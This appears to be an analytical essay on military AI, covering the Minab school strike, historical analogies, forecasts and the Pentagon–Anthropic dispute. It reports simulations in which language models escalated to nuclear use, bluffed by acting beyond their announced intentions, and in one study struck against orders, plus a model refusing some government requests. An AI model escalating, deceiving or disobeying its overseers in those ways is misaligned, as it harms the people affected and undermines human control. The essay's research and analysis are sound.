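On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified by name 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later lowered the total to 156. The school had just told families that it was closing because of the war. Many parents had not yet arrived, and some of those who had were killed with their children.

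President Trump suggested that Iran might be responsible. But by 11 March, American military investigators had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school, possibly because of old targeting data, The New York Times (2026) reported. Publicly, the United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects Iran's ruling system.

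There is little dispute that the data was old. The school building had once been part of the base but was later fenced off and converted, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite pictures showed the new walls and a separate entrance. The Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard, found that the school had a website. Anyone who searched for the address could have learned what the building was.

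Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-check intelligence that was years out of date, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

Accounts differ on what part AI played. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound had probably been on a list for years, and that software comparing old and new pictures might have caught the mistake. Officials gave The New York Times a similar account in March, blaming "human error in wartime". Klare, however, cites a preliminary military assessment that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, though he considers AI's part unclear.

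A Bloomberg investigation in September pointed more firmly to AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that they blamed poor intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates this, since AI was one of four causes they gave. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. It also reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

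These accounts may be compatible. Analysts could have entered the compound in a database years ago, and Maven could have drawn on that entry in 2026 and recommended it. People would then have made the error, and the software would have passed it on. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed out-of-date maps and databases. It is not yet known whether trust in Maven, or the pace it made possible, led people to skip a check they would otherwise have made before the Minab strike. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

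Everyone who has spoken about Minab also has a stake in who is blamed. People who built or championed Maven have reason to blame analysts, and commanders who ignored a warning have reason to blame the software.

### Did AI make the bombing faster and more accurate?

There is good evidence that AI made targeting faster. Albergotti reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. In an Air Force exercise in January, an AI system worked more than 100 times as fast as people at the same targeting task, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The number of targets struck, 13,000, is weaker evidence because it also depended on how many aircraft and bombs the Americans had, how weak Iran's air defences were, and how many targets analysts had listed before the war. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the Americans would have struck without Maven.

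It is harder to say whether AI made the bombing more accurate, partly because "accurate" can mean three things: that the bomb landed where the crew aimed it, that the software or the analyst identified the object there correctly, or that the object was a lawful target at the moment of the strike. The missiles at Minab seem to have landed where they were aimed, which is why they destroyed the school so completely.

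Most of the published figures concern the second sense. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. An experimental Air Force system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, and the current Maven may do much better. In the January exercise, 97 per cent of the AI's answers met a standard of "tactical viability", compared with 48 per cent of the human ones, but a workable strike plan can still send a missile to a school.

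Evidence on the third sense would have to come from checking strikes afterwards. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says that mistaken strikes often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it copies the existing process. He adds that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. His main worry is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

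Software that speeds up targeting can also increase the number of mistakes even when it lowers the error rate. Suppose analysts working by hand prepare 2,000 targets and get 2 per cent wrong. They make 40 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them prepare 13,000 targets, they make 130. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals in the weeks after Minab. Without the error rate of a similar campaign planned by hand, we can't tell whether AI made such strikes more or less likely for each target.

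### Did AI make the bombing more decisive?

The Pentagon argues that faster decisions give it an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools let his officers decide "faster than the enemy can react". If American aircraft hit a radar, see that it has survived and hit it again within the hour, Iran has no time to repair or move it. Four days into the war, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, called the results "historic". By then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, nearly 2,000 strikes had essentially neutralised Iran's air defences and reduced its ability to launch missiles.

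Those large tactical effects did not end the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that American forces had few listed targets left. In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The administration has announced the end of the operation, but Just Security points out that the armed conflict continues. Trump and his vice-president have accepted that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

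Arquilla argues that this was predictable, because bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, and the Korean War still ended in a draw. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of bombing, then collapsed when aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. He accepts that 78 days of bombing helped get Serbian troops out of Kosovo in 1999. In his view, generals hoped AI would finally let bombing win wars by itself, as airmen had promised since the 1920s, but it did not.

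He writes that bombing did little to help the ground troops who fought Iraq in 1991, but many historians think weeks of air attack had badly weakened the Iraqi army before those troops moved. The failure to defeat Iran also doesn't show that AI made no difference, since the same campaign might have gone worse without it. Still, the supporters claimed a decisive advantage, so the burden of proof is on them, and no such advantage has been evident in nine months of war.

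Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems exist to produce as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether hitting them will bring victory. He thinks leaders confused hitting targets with winning. Small Wars Journal summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, that further strikes could still limit Iran's options and create leverage, but would be less and less useful without a plan to turn the damage into a political result.

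Arquilla thinks armed forces should use AI mainly to support troops in battle, as Ukraine does with its drones. The evidence from Ukraine supports him on tactical effects, since small drones have helped a smaller army hold off a larger one. But they have not won the war for Ukraine, partly because Russia has them too.

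## Is AI enough like earlier weapons for the comparison to help?

The fighting in Ukraine and Iran is too recent to show much about how AI will change war over several decades, so people look to older technologies for guidance. Analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become dominant. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

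### What scholars take from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language writing that was mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case. She excluded works that barely examined that case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to uses such as AI weapons. Her sample therefore omits part of the debate about military AI and includes only writers who thought the comparison was worth making.

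Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. The studies of the 1930s and 1940s by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe belong to the first. Writers on security borrow ideas about deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate other countries through AI would expect those countries to sabotage its AI systems. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety could increase the danger if it encouraged countries to deploy immature AI sooner.

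Many writers on institutions consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most stress the idea's limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Writers on domestic safety look mainly at nuclear power. One proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as modern nuclear regulation does.

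Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, and it provides cautionary examples of failed policies, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments have seriously considered similar ones. Working out why inspections would fail for software is useful too, even though the answer depends on a difference between the two technologies.

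This is a convincing defence of using the comparison to design policy. But Hatz studied how scholars use the comparison, not whether it improved forecasts. She also notes that the relevant part of nuclear history keeps changing. Early works looked at the 1940s and recent ones at later treaties and inspections, so the best comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

### Command, safety and the "Manhattan Project"

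Gibbons thinks writers have given too little attention to three parts of the nuclear comparison: who is in command, what safety means, and what people imply when they talk about a Manhattan Project.

Gibbons sees a similarity in how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear missiles can kill multitudes within half an hour of the order, while a released AI model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. Asking who can give the order is therefore less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, because it leaves out everyone who uses the model after its release.

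Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also mislead people into thinking that engineers have made AI equally safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that armed forces are lowering safety standards to adopt large AI models, and argues that these models should meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other critical systems. The nuclear comparison is helpful if people use it to set a safety standard for AI, not as evidence that AI already meets it.

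The Manhattan Project had one clear goal, a working bomb, and its leaders could tell when they had reached it. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Gibbons wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it less. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues against racing at all, because the Manhattan Project's scientists kept building the bomb after the danger of a German one had largely passed. The congressional commission drew the opposite lesson from the project.

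In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) suspects that people choose comparisons that comfort them. He argues that the nuclear arms race is a reassuring precedent because the countries involved managed it. Some people compare AI to the bomb to cause alarm, so his suspicion doesn't fit everyone, but it is a good reason to ask why someone has chosen a particular comparison.

### The case for learning from arms control

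*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defends the nuclear comparison on three grounds. It argues that military AI poses risks on a similar scale, that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust and checking on each other, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence.

The record of arms control is the best of these reasons because it contains solutions to hard practical problems. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from the outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors learned to tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The other reasons are weaker, since many people dispute the scale of the risk, and familiarity makes a comparison easier to explain but no more accurate.

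Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody can yet inspect AI this way. Researchers can examine parts of a model's inner workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI treaties, and that governments could start with *confidence-building measures*, such as telling one another about their military AI research.

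Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also draws warnings from arms control, starting with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Those talks failed, and the treaty governments signed that summer still allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent, and that countries should do it before they attempt international rules.

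### Five differences that affect forecasts

The earlier weapons each had a few main uses, while AI is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that people use it across the economy and it improves many other technologies. The lesson of the MIRV therefore applies less well to AI. American officials could predict the MIRV's effect fairly well by multiplying the number of missiles by the warheads on each, and a treaty could have banned that one device. Nobody can count AI that way, because an army might use the same model to translate intercepted messages and to schedule truck repairs. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is also harder to apply, since each use of AI has its own cost and requires its own reorganisation.

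Private companies lead the development of AI, while the American government ran the Manhattan Project and decided who could know about it. This weakens the lessons from General Groves's secrecy and from the Baruch Plan, because a deal between governments would not by itself bind the people who build the technology. The interests to consider also differ, since the RAF wanted to protect its independence and an AI company wants to impress customers and investors. Private development of weapons is not new, as Gatling and Maxim were private inventors and Vickers was a private company. The bigger change is that AI companies sell to the public as well as to armies.

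Rivals can also copy much of what an AI model does without stealing it. In *distillation*, they ask a public model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can do this with the commercial models behind the Pentagon's systems. This weakens the lesson that governments can slow the spread of a weapon by controlling a scarce material, as they have with enriched uranium and plutonium. Some of the writers in Hatz's review want to control advanced computer chips instead. That may work for a while, but chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and anyone who gets hold of a trained model can run it without repeating the training. But easy copying strengthens the lesson of Groves's forecast, which is that rivals may catch up much sooner than the leader expects.

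AI changes from month to month, so the lesson that armies should study recent wars applies less well to it. Observers in Manchuria in 1904 saw machine guns broadly like those of 1914, so their reports were still useful ten years later, whereas a report on AI can be out of date within a year. Rapid change is a problem for treaties too. Kissinger, who had come to regret the MIRV, warned in 2023 with the political scientist Graham Allison that AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating. The first SALT talks took two and a half years, during which missiles changed much less than AI does now.

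No single test has revealed what AI can do. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, changed the world, and asks whether an AI far more capable than people would be a similar turning point. The bomb's sudden appearance gave Bohr's ideas about international control a hearing they would not otherwise have had. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, governments may never have such a moment, so the history of 1946 is a poor guide to when they will act. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's CISAC, suggests that nuclear winter is a closer comparison than nuclear attack, and warns that thinking in terms of a sudden attack encourages all-or-nothing policies.

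The lack of a clear test also weakens lessons about deterrence, which works only if a rival knows roughly what weapons you have. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion with their own instruments. But in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a collection by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that a country could gain by pretending to have powerful military AI, because outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

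### Electricity

In the same collection, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a fighter plane. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the most detailed version of this comparison. It explains that factories gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial generators.

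Ding and Dafoe find the same pattern in armed forces. Electricity improved searchlights, gunnery and communications, and it helped factories produce far more weapons. Few people foresaw this, because many expected one spectacular electrical weapon. In 1896 a writer predicted rays that would revolutionise war. Gatling imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electricity more than almost anyone, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

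In the 1930s, Britain's Air Ministry was worried by rumours of a German death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a weapon unlikely and proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead. Radar, which did much to prove forecasts about the bomber wrong, owed something to that inquiry.

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia before 1914 to test whether a general-purpose technology spreads differently from a single weapon. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications, for which it lacked engineers and suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a broad industrial base matters more for a general-purpose technology than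 one good device, so being able to copy an AI model may not be enough to use it well. The evidence covers only one pair of countries, though, and the contrast between the two technologies is imperfect, since Russian submarines also suffered from dependence on German engines.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if the current wave of AI, which began in the early 2010s, follows electricity's timetable, its greatest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. AI's use in the Iran war doesn't refute this. Navies used radio in war sixteen years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but its largest effects came much later. Ding and Dafoe accept, however, that new technologies may now spread faster. AI can also speed its own adoption in a way electricity could not, by writing much of the software that an army needs to use it.

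### The machine gun

Shah and Kirchhoff (2024) compare AI to the Maxim gun in *The U.S. Military Is Not Ready for the New Era of Warfare*, excerpted on the website OODA Loop. They begin with a battle in 1893 in what is now Zimbabwe. About 700 men on the British side, with five Maxims, helped drive off more than 5,000 Ndebele warriors. They killed some 1,500 of them and lost only a handful of British soldiers. Shah and Kirchhoff see the battle as a sign of the future and think AI is about to bring an even bigger revolution.

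The numbers are roughly right. The National Interest's *Maxim's Machine Gun Slaughtered Hundreds of Thousands of People* gives up to 6,000 attackers, more than 1,600 dead and four British casualties, and adds that many attackers had rifles. But like other colonial battles, this one could not show what would happen when both sides had machine guns. It seems prophetic largely because we know what followed. William Hartung, a critic of military spending, points out that Shah and Kirchhoff helped build the Pentagon's innovation unit, and in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial* he accuses them of promoting AI weapons while ignoring the risks.

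Other writers use the machine gun as a warning. Big Think's *Hyperwar* argues that commanders kept using outdated tactics until 1918, and that armies will have to adapt again, this time to AI's faster reactions. How long that will take is a reasonable question, but this account leaves out how much officers already knew about machine guns in 1914. Readers who accept it may conclude that armies only need to be better informed about AI.

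The journalist Kelsey Atherton draws a more careful lesson. *Gatling, AI, and a Whirling Cavalcade of Unforeseeable Consequence* discusses Gatling's hope that his gun would lead to smaller armies alongside a contest that the Pentagon's research agency held in August 2020. An AI program flew a simulated F-16 against a human pilot and won all five fights. The program had perfect information, and some of its turns would have broken a real pilot's neck.

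Atherton finds it plausible either that commanders who fear an enemy's AI may become more cautious, or that they may trust their own AI too much and attack first. Atherton leans towards the second reading of this result, partly because leaders on both sides understand human error and can use it as a reason to step back from war. That is harder after a machine has acted in ways nobody can explain. The machine gun is a useful precedent for this worry because it mainly helped defenders, yet generals still ordered attacks. But it doesn't show which reading is right.

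This table compares AI with the three technologies on the five differences.

| Feature of AI | Atomic bomb | Machine gun | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a very wide range of uses. | No | No | Yes |
| Private inventors and companies led its development. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals can copy it without building new factories. | No | No | No |
| It changes greatly within months. | No | No | No |
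| Its importance emerged gradually, without one decisive test. | No | Yes | Yes |

Electricity is the closest match, but none of the three could spread or change as quickly as AI, which makes their timetables especially unreliable.

### Does war suit AI?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay considers the conditions that AI needs, rather than comparing it to any one weapon. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) argues that AI succeeds in business because stable institutions supply it with good data and agreed goals. The goals matter because a program can predict rain, but someone still has to decide whether carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble. In war, data is scarce, the enemy tries to corrupt it, and people on the same side often disagree about what they want. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful in military work that resembles peacetime office work, such as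 logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis.

He also objects to imagining a new weapon used against an enemy that hasn't adapted to it. A drone swarm might defeat a present-day company of soldiers, but that company would have changed by the time it faced one. One-sided battles such as Omdurman are rare, and armies try hard to avoid another such defeat.

Lindsay's best precedent is the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. The programmers would have had to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and they could not have tested the system realistically before it was used in a war.

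Recent wars partly support Lindsay's theory. Maven speeds up a targeting process that already had databases, standard forms and fixed steps, and the Minab strike involved old data. In Ukraine, AI mostly handles only the last part of a drone's flight. But the theory is hard to disprove, because one can nearly always find some stable routine behind a success. Lindsay also described the AI of 2023 as automated prediction and considered more general AI science fiction. Models now write complex software and carry out long tasks with little help, so they need much less of the fixed routine he thought essential.

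### Sound and unsound uses

Comparing AI with earlier weapons is a good way to find questions. Someone who has read about convoys will ask what an enemy would change in response to AI, and someone who has read about the Baruch Plan will ask how a proposal to control AI looks to the country that is behind. The comparison can also expose assumptions. People who want a new Manhattan Project, for example, assume that the AI race has an end point, and they should be able to say what it is.

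History can also disprove a claim that something is impossible. The Soviet Union let foreigners take neutron measurements of its missiles, so it is false that hostile powers will never let foreigners inspect their most secret weapons. Governments may still refuse to allow similar inspections of AI.

Comparisons are much less useful for predicting outcomes. Nuclear weapons were invented only once, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often such an invention leads to an arms race, a treaty or a war. People can also choose whichever case supports what they already believe. A simple check is to repeat the argument with a different comparison. If AI is like electricity, armies may have decades to adapt to it, but if it is like the Maxim gun in 1893, an unprepared army could lose in a morning. If a recommendation depends on which comparison we pick, we need evidence about AI itself, such as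 how quickly armies are learning to use it and how well their opponents are responding.

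## What is now predicted of military AI, and how can such forecasts be tested?

The four most common predictions about military AI are that it will give one country a decisive advantage, speed up war and cause unintended escalation, make war more precise and less deadly, and weaken nuclear deterrence by exposing hidden forces.

### A decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to do AI research would make many years of progress in a very short time. He argued that a country could also use such AI to design weapons, and that a lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991.

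Stephen Biddle's theory weakens the comparison with Iraq, because it attributes the full effect of American weapons there partly to the Iraqis' own lack of skill. Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity gives another reason for doubt, since a country needs engineers, suppliers and trained users to turn a general-purpose technology into military strength. The United States had far better AI than Iran in 2026 and has not won that war. This counts against people who expected a decisive advantage from the AI that armed forces already have, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who had much more capable AI in mind.

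In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang plan for the possibility that this prediction is right. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would spy on the project and then disrupt it, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking the data centres. Knowing this, each government would hold back. They think this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, largely exists already because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

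The threatened sabotage would have to come before the danger arrives, based on a guess about what a rival's software will soon be able to do, whereas nuclear retaliation under mutual assured destruction follows an attack that everyone can see. There is no agreed line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance, and a government that waits too long may lose its chance to act. That creates a reason to strike early, much like the first-strike incentive that MIRVs created. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because engineers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. The proposal's one advantage over a treaty is that it doesn't require rivals to let inspectors in.

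### Faster war and unintended escalation

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI could widen a conflict. For example, an autonomous weapon patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back before any officer could stop it. They also warn that even before anyone deploys such weapons, governments may overestimate a rival's AI because they can't tell how well it works. Those governments may then spend heavily to keep up, and may even look for a war in which to test their own AI.

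Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued nearly the opposite in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They expect confusion and friction instead of rapid robotic wars, because AI depends on good data and human judgement, and an enemy will attack both. Wars so far fit their view at least as well as the opposing one. Targeting has become much faster, but the front in Ukraine moves slowly, and there is no publicly known case of software starting or widening a war by itself.

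Most of the evidence for escalation comes from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models act as the leaders of countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. In a 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

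### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed experiment of this kind appeared in February 2026. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

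On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, without seeing the opponent's choice. This let Payne measure bluffing. The models usually did what they had announced, but when Claude's actions reached the nuclear levels, most went further than it had announced.

Payne measured escalation with a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw a written description of each action but not its score. Complete surrender scored −95 and a return to the starting position scored 0. Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, began at 125, and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. A threat of strategic nuclear strikes scored 850, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice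 with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever picked one of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes did little to deter the opponent, which de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 such moves.

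GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 to 900. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

Real crises might not go the same way, for several reasons. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so each appearance accounts for 7 percentage points in the table. A threat that scored 850 also counted as passing 450, so the first column may include games in which a model threatened strategic strikes without using any weapon. Payne accepts that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Some scenarios pushed the models towards risk by telling them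 that an opportunity might not come again. Accidents also occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

The larger problem is that a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. Real leaders also have advisers, allies and private channels to the enemy. Only models played in Payne's games, so the results can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne cites some evidence that they would, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

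Armed forces are more likely to use a model to sort information or suggest options than to let it decide on a nuclear strike. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network uses AI to analyse incoming information and includes links to nuclear command. For such uses, we need to know how officers respond to a model's advice, which Payne's games did not test. The games are still a good reason not to assume that a model will advise restraint.

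### More precise and less deadly

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed a target. It also can't kill out of anger or revenge. This is a serious argument, since frightened and angry soldiers have killed many civilians.

Military AI depends on the machine identifying objects correctly, even in unfamiliar places. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to identify vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in a desert. Commanders may not notice the problem until the fighting starts, because the system did well in exercises.

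Accurate targeting may not reduce deaths if it leads to many more strikes, or if leaders who expect few civilian deaths become more willing to start a war. The campaign against Iran can't show whether AI targeting reduces deaths, because nobody has published civilian deaths per strike with and without AI.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. They argue that accurate missiles threaten silos, and that better sensors threaten the submarines and mobile launchers that survive by hiding. AI could add to the danger by searching huge quantities of satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for them.

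In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, and the defender can respond with decoys, jamming and new hiding places.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a country hides ten missile submarines, each able to destroy many cities, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35 per cent chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99 per cent for each submarine, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives.

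No government has publicly shown that it can do anything close to this. But a country doesn't know how well its enemy can see, and fear alone may lead it to build more warheads, plan to launch on warning, or automate its retaliation. Payne cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because they leave people less control. This could strengthen deterrence while making an accident more dangerous.

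### Will limits on use hold?

Many forecasts about military AI assume that a person will keep approving each strike. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested whether an AI company can help enforce such a limit.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

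Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough for them. He also said the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

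The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a conservative policy institute, argues that a company can refuse the government's business, but that the military can't depend on a company that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

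On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then applied that label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"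 during a military operation.

Lin's findings make it hard to see how Anthropic could cause such a shutdown. But a model can refuse a request because of its training or built-in safeguards, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a government health agency. The risk of refusals is a reason to test each model before using it, as the Pentagon does, but a weaker reason to object to a limit in a contract.

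Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

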